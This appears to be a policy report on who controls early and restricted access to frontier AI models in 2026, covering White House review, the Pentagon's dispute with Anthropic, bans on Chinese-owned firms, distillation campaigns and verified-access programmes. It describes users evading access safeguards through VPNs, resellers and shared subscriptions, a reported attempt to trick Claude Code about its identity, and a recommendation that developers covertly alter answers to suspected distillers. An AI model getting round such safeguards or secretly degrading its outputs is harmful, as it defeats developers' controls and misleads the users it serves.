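The framework is also supposed to cover the trusted partners who get a model before the public. In August, outsiders did not know which organisations would qualify, or whether any foreign government could. By September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, a place on the list was among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and people outside the administration were still confused. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September.

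OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, to businesses first. Ruberry (2026) notes in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that Astra was the company's first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking, which Sol had not reached. There appears to be no public evidence that officials picked those businesses, as they reportedly did for Sol. If OpenAI chose them on its own, the government loosened its control over early access just as the models became more dangerous, which would be unexpected under either explanation. If officials did choose them, the process was even less visible than in June.

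Companies seem to have kept much of the choice over who gets early access, since in November Anthropic was itself deciding on applications to use Mythos 5.2. Officials could still influence those decisions privately, but an open application process leaves less room for a secret list of users.

### Early testing and secret criteria

There are good reasons for the government to test models early. A developer judging its own model has a commercial reason to find it safe, and government testers can use classified knowledge that no company has. Officials can also start fixing their own systems before attackers get a comparable tool. Sol's review delayed public access by less than two weeks. Even Altman, who disliked the arrangement, told CNBC that a company wanting broad access for a powerful model needs to be confident in its safety claims.

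Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the United States most. The June order therefore classifies the benchmarking process. But this reasoning does not apply to the rest of the framework, because attackers gain very little from knowing how a hospital applies to be a trusted partner, or whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations during the 30 days.

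Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, made the charge of arbitrary power bluntly when OpenAI announced the limits on Sol: "No law. No process. No oversight." The White House framework has since established a process, but outsiders cannot read it. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter first reported by Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, because they have seen the rules and most smaller ones have not.

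The disadvantage is probably slight for most small developers, because the framework exempts open models and is unlikely to cover less advanced ones. It would be more serious for a start-up developing a closed model near the frontier. The start-up could not tell whether the rules covered it or whether to allow an extra month before launch, while OpenAI and Anthropic could plan around terms they had discussed with the people who wrote them.

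The larger favour may go to customers, since a security company that gets a new model two weeks before its competitors can find flaws and sell the repairs while the others wait. Officials who control the list could use it to reward friends or punish critics. Nothing public shows that they have done so, but evidence would be hard to find because the list is unpublished. Altman also confirmed in July that talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI were continuing. A stake would give the government a financial interest in a company whose releases it reviews and whose first customers it helps to choose.

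Early testing is therefore poor evidence of a bid for control, since a government worried only about safety would want it too. Secret criteria for choosing customers are better evidence, because they benefit whoever chooses far more than they improve safety. But governments keep many things secret out of habit, so the secrecy is still only modest evidence. The White House could help settle the matter at little risk by publishing the criteria now and naming each model's early users once the model is public, which for Sol would have been 9 July.

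## Government-only models and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government sees some models early and also uses versions that the public never gets. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a family of such models for national security staff who work in classified environments. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its last two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security.

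### How Claude Gov differs from public Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had Claude Gov by March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. The models could run on top-secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic said they were better at languages important to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data. It also said they "refuse less" when they handle classified information, which would help an analyst who needs to summarise intercepted messages about a bomb plot.

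Much of what outsiders know about Claude Gov comes from Anthropic's later lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes protections on the commercial model that are weaker or absent on the government one:

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity and can intervene | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene |
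| Usage policy in January 2026 | General restrictions | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The two prohibitions were therefore contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

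Some reasons for relaxing refusals are mundane. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model it was using refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. In August 2025 Anthropic also agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, so the customers were no longer only military and intelligence agencies.

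OpenAI, Google and xAI launched their own government services in the summer of 2025, and the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with them and Anthropic. It is much less clear how far the other three have relaxed their models' refusals.

### Preferential and exclusive access

A government has preferential access if it gets a model earlier than other users or with fewer limits, and exclusive access if nobody else has the capability. Claude Gov is available only to government customers, but there is no public evidence that it was far more capable than Anthropic's commercial models of the time. The developer also keeps a copy of any model it supplies, so a government could have a model entirely to itself only by building one or taking over the company that did.

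The public evidence therefore shows preferential access, including to Mythos Preview, which was available to both the NSA and the Glasswing members. But a secret government model, like companies' internal models, would leave few public traces.

A government version with fewer restrictions can also give the government nearly exclusive access to help with a particular task. If every public frontier model refuses to plan a break-in to a foreign network but the government's version will do it, only the government can get this help from the best models. Everyone else would have to use an open-weight model that is some months behind.

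### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. His objection on weapons was mainly practical, since Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency could combine lawfully obtained records into a detailed file on every citizen. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected only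 Americans, however, and its policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence.

The Pentagon's main argument was that commanders who answer to an elected president should decide how to fight within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because an officer might have to make that call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also supports the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

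Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

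Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic the next day, and hours later OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety arrangements as "safety theater".

### What the government barred

President Trump and Hegseth announced their first measures on social media on 27 February. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March of two designations under different laws. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says the government had never applied such a designation to an American company.

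| Measure | What it barred | Outcome in court by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, with six months for some to phase them out | A California judge ruled that agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
| Hegseth's post | Military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic | The same judge ruled it unlawful, after the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
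| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | The same judge set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Hegseth's post went furthest. Under it, a company using Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out when it suspended the first three measures in March.

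Even the narrower measures discourage customers who are legally free to use Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

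### Two rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that section 3252 did not apply. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

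She based much of her reasoning on how the officials behaved. The two limits had been in place for years while the Pentagon vetted Anthropic, gave it a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Michael ran the negotiations and also wrote the risk assessment, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The morning after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

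The government's account of the danger also changed. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and cited only the risk that the company might tamper with future versions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and said the difference was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

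The Pentagon won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. Section 4713, from a 2018 law, defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judges Katsas and Rao read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever.

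The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" meant something deliberately subversive and deceptive, and that the law did not cover a contractor that was honest about its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

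The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the rulings are compatible on the law, but the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, mainly because of the timing and Michael's continued negotiations. The majority does have a reasonable point about training. A company that thinks a use is wrong may well train its next model to refuse it, and a buyer might not discover this until the model is in service. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reading could cover any supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects to the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

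On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force.

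### Why the dispute is hard to read as an indicator

In most of the cases so far, a developer or a government has restricted what less powerful users can do. In this dispute, Anthropic restricted the government's use of Claude, and the government cut Anthropic off in response. Counting who has access would probably give the wrong impression of both steps. Anthropic's limits restrained its most powerful customer, although they look like a company increasing its control over a capability. The Pentagon appeared to give up a capability by excluding Claude, but officials were demanding unrestricted use from every supplier.

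Officials most likely made the designations because they wanted to establish that the government sets the terms, and were angry that Anthropic had argued with them in public. Security concerns explain the designations poorly. A department that seriously feared sabotage would be unlikely to keep the product for up to six more months, and the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. A wish to hoard Claude is no better an explanation, since the Pentagon was removing it.

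Either outcome would give one side power that others might reasonably resent. If Anthropic wins, AI companies can refuse particular military uses and risk losing only that business. If the government wins, a company that refuses a lawful use also risks a designation that can scare away its other customers. As things stand, a government victory would concentrate control more. Anthropic's supposed veto was weak, because the company could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude, and by Hegseth's own account there were many other suppliers. The threat of designation could affect all of those suppliers at once.

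This judgement assumes that the law leaves room for abuse, and that the executive's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what is lawful. It also shares the exclusive-access argument's concern that AI will take over work from soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. A supplier's refusal would then be one of the few checks left, though a contract is a weak check if nobody outside the Pentagon can monitor it.

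If one company had a model far better than anyone else's, the Pentagon could not easily switch suppliers, and an unelected chief executive would have a say over national defence. Hegseth's complaint about a veto would then be largely right, even if the company's limits were sensible. Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

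## Countries cut off or kept waiting

The Pentagon could bargain with Anthropic, threaten it and buy from its competitors, but a bank in Frankfurt or a software company in Shanghai has far less leverage over an American developer. Outright bans have mainly affected Chinese companies. Allied countries can buy the public models but have had to wait for the strongest versions.

### From blocking places to blocking owners

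OpenAI never officially offered its API in mainland China, but developers there used it for years anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI told them by email that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries and regions on 9 July. Chinese cloud companies quickly offered to move these developers to their own models. Eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

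OpenAI was testing for location, or where a request comes from. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic added a test of ownership. It now refuses companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it does not serve, "regardless of where they operate", in the wording quoted by the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* adds that the rule also covers customers who get Claude through a cloud provider. The two tests can give opposite answers:

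| Customer | Location test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|
| A German carmaker's office in Shanghai | Refused | Accepted |
| A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore | Accepted | Refused |
| A Singapore company that is 40% Chinese-owned | Accepted | Accepted |
| A Chinese student in Paris | Accepted | Does not apply |

Anthropic applies both tests, so the carmaker's Shanghai office still cannot use Claude. Citizenship is not a criterion in either test, though it was in the export-control order of June 2026.

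Anthropic made the change because Chinese companies had been using Claude through foreign subsidiaries. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel such companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, wherever their offices are. This is a reasonable security concern, and acting on it cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to an executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). But the companies most likely to lose access included ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which develop competing models, and Anthropic also wanted to stop them from using Claude to develop those models faster. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) describes the aim as preventing an American adversary from advancing in AI, which is broader than preventing any particular misuse.

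Both tests are easy to evade. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Beijing appear to be somewhere else, and a reseller can pass on requests under its own name, so the developer never learns who sent them. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reports that Claude's users in China routinely found such workarounds. An ownership rule probably works best against large companies that sign contracts under their own names and worry about being caught.

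### Distillation and the September advisory

Distillation gives developers a reason to care about customers who only send prompts to a model. A company sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The company never gets the stronger model's weights, but its own model gains some of the same skills at much lower cost. The technique is common and often harmless, since developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

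On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

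Much of the traffic allegedly went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around regional limits and make requests hard to trace. The companies also spread their requests over several providers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. According to the agencies, MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

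Beijing rejected the accusations. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry called on the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

Some of the advisory's details are wrong or beside the point. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September, months after V3 and R1 first came out. The agencies may have mixed in details from later campaigns. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

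These mistakes are a reason to doubt the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI. They don't make the main accusation false, and Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar accusations.

In June, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Shen that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work, because its classifiers check the request itself. A VPN does not get around that check. Yet the agencies say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about ten weeks by the date of the advisory, not counting the export-control shutdown, so if the agencies are right, the classifiers failed to prevent this soon after the model's release.

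The advisory's executive summary says the campaigns threaten "U.S. technological leadership" and cut the time and money that Chinese companies need to train a frontier model. It does not make the safety argument for stopping distillation, which is that the copying company does not have to add safeguards as good as the original's and may publish the weights. The summary's reasoning is much closer to the control explanation, applied to a country's lead instead of a company's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that same day that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. That may be too confident, since a company that catches up cheaply has more money left for its own research.

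The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altering responses this way closely resembles the hidden limit in Fable 5 that Anthropic withdrew in June after its allies objected, and it has the same drawback for researchers whom a developer wrongly suspects.

### China's own export controls

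On 16 October 2026 China proposed restrictions of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. China would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The banned group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data as banned. Exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, the skill that first led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, would need a licence.

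The exemptions are broad. The commerce ministry explained them in a set of questions and answers, carried by the news site Phoenix as 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). For AI technologies in the licensed group, they work roughly like this:

| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service, or as a light version on the user's own device | No export licence |
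| As open source | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| On a Chinese company's own cloud or computing centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the revision was not aimed at any country.

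The draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June, in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick barred foreigners from using two models that never left Anthropic's servers. China would let foreigners use its models online but would control transfers of the technology behind them. The exemption for online access means a foreigner could still ask a restricted Chinese model to find software flaws, but the developer could monitor that user and cut them off, which is the usual argument for structured access.

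The lenient treatment of open source is harder to explain on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. Commercial interests explain it better, because free and cheap models have won Chinese developers many users abroad. But the automatic licence still requires a filing, so officials would learn what a company plans to publish and could later make approval less automatic.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not go that far. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, while the government works on the final rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-affiliated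 account's announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had by 22 October completed registration to publish models and license them abroad. So far, the new controls have given Beijing more information about exports without stopping the best-known ones.

### European requests for Mythos

European officials began asking for access to Mythos within two weeks of its announcement. All eleven of Project Glasswing's named launch partners were American, including the bank JPMorganChase. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that on 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access, "to avoid competitive distortions". Eight days later the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged EU authorities to ask Anthropic or the Trump administration for access. He told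 Reinhard Becker of Reuters that European banks needed the model to protect themselves.

Restricting access can also affect competition, as Nagel points out. Banks compete partly on how safe customers think they are, so a bank that can use a restricted model to repair its software before attackers get a similar one has an advantage over a bank that cannot. Even a purely defensive restriction can therefore favour the companies and countries that get access first.

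Anthropic's June expansion added foreign members, including a South Korean company. Ten days later, the export-control order cut them off, and the first list Lutnick approved contained only American organisations.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited even longer. Anthropic had promised it Mythos 5 in June, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), but ENISA got the model only in September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the first selected partners had received it three months earlier. The export controls account for less than three weeks of that gap. By the time the European Commission confirmed the access on 10 September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use.

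OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports an EU spokesman's statement that ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing that model only on 3 September and rated its hacking ability "Critical". If the US government had a firm policy against giving the EU such models, it did not apply that policy to OpenAI. Anthropic's bad relations with the administration more likely explain the difference, and its shortage of computing power may have contributed.

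### Britain's testers

Britain had been in a better position than the EU. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5's safeguards in June, under voluntary arrangements with the developers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

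A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" "because they're American companies". Anthropic had apparently already complied, as it did not give AISI Mythos 5.1. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it was unclear in September whether it had complied too.

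Governments ordinarily want to protect their own country first, but it makes little sense to keep AISI waiting, because it tests models for dangers that concern Americans too. If it finds a flaw in the safeguards before release, the developer can fix it for everyone, whereas after release AISI can do little more than report flaws in a model already on sale. Early access would add little security risk, since AISI had handled earlier models and is part of a close ally's government. The request is therefore better explained by a wish for American priority than by a fear of misuse.

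### Will restricted access become permanent?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, saw the restrictions on Mythos as the start of a lasting change. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, argued in the spring of 2026 that three pressures would make unlimited access to frontier models the exception, and that each would strengthen the others:

1. Security. Developers hold back dangerous models, and governments then turn that practice into a general rule. Distillation adds a commercial reason, because a company cannot earn back its research costs if competitors can copy a model within six months.
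2. Scarce computing power. Selling one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing, but each new user of a frontier model takes up expensive chips. A large foreign market therefore has less bargaining power than it had with Microsoft.
3. Politics. Once the US government has a formal role in deciding who gets access, it can use that role to win trade disputes or put pressure on allies.

Leicht expects each new model to be released in stages. American security agencies would get it first, possibly to attack adversaries as well as to repair their own systems. Trusted defenders, most of them American, would come next, followed by companies that pass demanding checks. Everyone else would get limited products, and would get full use of a model only when its successor was already going through the same stages.

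Parts of this forecast proved accurate. The June executive order gave the government a period of early access before trusted partners, the first approved list for Mythos 5 was American, and the White House later put its own testers ahead of Britain's. But the public did not have to wait for the next generation of models. Sol became publicly available 13 days after its preview began, and from June onwards Anthropic released a public Fable model alongside each new Mythos. By November, the wait for access applied mainly to hacking and some biology, and anyone in a supported country could use the same models for most other purposes.

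Developers can also deal with dangerous abilities without limiting a model to so few users. The Next Web reports that in April OpenAI offered a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of vetted defenders, while Mythos went to about fifty organisations. GPT-5.4-Cyber was weaker at finding flaws, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it shows that a company can run a restricted release on a much larger scale.

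Many governments outside the United States have a different reply to Leicht, that they can manage with models that are good enough. Chinese and open-weight models are only months behind, and the draft Chinese controls would not restrict online access. Leicht answers that companies and defenders need the best model because they compete with others who have it. This is convincing for a cybersecurity agency, which may face attackers with the newest tools, but much less so for a tax office or a school, where last year's model may be enough.

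Critics of Anthropic blame the company for all this and think it was seeking control. Leicht agrees that limiting access harms start-ups and slows innovation, but he thinks any leading developer would have faced the same pressures. OpenAI's decision to limit access to its own strongest cybersecurity model supports his view.

Leicht proposes that allied countries bargain for access by hosting American data centres. They would offer cheap energy in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models, and could cut off a data centre's electricity if the company broke the guarantee. That threat might encourage companies to lobby Washington against new restrictions. But it would have been little use on 12 June, when Anthropic had a few hours to obey a legal order that no contract with a foreign government could override. A country that cut off the power would also lose any services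 the data centre was still providing. Leicht's suggestion of hardening software and biological defences seems sounder, because it removes some of the reason for restricting models.

### Why availability maps mislead

A country missing from a developer's published list of the countries it serves has not necessarily been shut out, because some gaps have nothing to do with security. In spring 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, after the country's privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries that May but left out the EU until July, while it dealt with questions from Ireland's data regulator. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to people and companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

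On a map of access to AI models, Italy in April 2023 looks the same as a country under a security ban, but the two gaps differ in who caused them and what would close them. OpenAI returned to Italy after changing its privacy notices and adding age checks, while a Chinese-owned company can satisfy Anthropic's ownership rule only by changing its owners. Local regulations also usually stop at the border, so an Italian could have used ChatGPT on a trip to France, whereas the ownership rule still applies to a Chinese company in Singapore. This second difference distinguishes only some cases, because location blocks imposed for security reasons also stop at the border.

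The stated reason for a country's lack of access is not always the only one. When Meta withheld Llama 3.2, it was also campaigning for looser European rules, and the missing product was a useful argument in that campaign. American developers refuse to serve China, but Chinese authorities also block foreign chatbots and require approval for public AI services. People in Shanghai would therefore still not be able to use Claude freely if Anthropic dropped its ban.

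Maps also miss most of the restrictions on allies. In early September 2026, Europeans could buy Fable 5.1, so a map would have shown the EU as fully served while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos. A map made the week of the export-control order would have overstated the restrictions on the United States. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone that week, so the map would have shown the country as cut off, even though its government was trying to keep the model from foreigners.

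## Identity checks and verified-access programmes

Two people who pay for the same model can get different help from it if only one of them has passed an identity check. These checks are usually called "know your customer" (KYC) checks, a term from banking. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer verified access, mainly to people who work in computer security or biology.

### Why checks can widen access

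The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person could be the programmer who will repair the code or a thief who has stolen it. An AI developer that sees only the text has to help both or refuse both.

Checking who applicants are could let a developer relax its safeguards for approved applicants at much lower risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people want help writing exploits and 200 of them are criminals. If a check approves 80% of the honest applicants but only 2% of the criminals, it lets through 7,840 honest people and 4 criminals. The share of criminals falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,000, but the check also turns away 1,960 honest people.

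Nobody outside the companies knows how well the real checks separate the two groups. Criminals can pass a passport check because it only confirms who someone is. The check still ties the account to a person the police could find, and makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. It doesn't stop a thief from taking over an approved account, so both companies also require approved users to have strong sign-in security.

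### OpenAI's organisation check and Daybreak

OpenAI first introduced identity checks for businesses and programmers who use its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) describes the process OpenAI introduced that April, which gave access to advanced models to organisations that could produce a government ID from a supported country. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may check a business's details against official registers and tax records, screen the business for risk, and ask a representative for a physical ID and a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

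That check mostly establishes that a customer is real. Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched in February 2026, also considers the customer's work. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now runs it under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and testing patches, and Red also covers attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them.

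OpenAI sets out these steps for an individual who wants Blue:

1. Be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.
2. Turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords, and register a physical security key.
3. Pass an identity check.
4. Wait for a decision, which may be a refusal even if everything else went well.

Organisations follow a different route, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. They fill in a form about their security work, and the identity-checking company Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then decides which tier they may use, and an administrator turns it on for particular staff or projects. Red needs separate approval, and individuals cannot apply for it. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, needs another approval in addition to the one for Red.

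Monitoring is harder when the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or answers after processing them, an arrangement called zero data retention. Daybreak does not include zero data retention. Customers who already have it can generally use GPT-6 Cyber through the API only with Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, this system looks for patterns of misuse across related requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff.

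### Anthropic's programmes for security and biology

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with a single level of access. In October the company split it into three tiers, all of which now include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
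| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity or business registration, the work, basic account security | Also the team's record, staff background checks and control of devices | Also authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access is not enough |
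| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A company with its own team of testers has to document its security programme, name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show certificates, published research or an edited test report. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, among other things.

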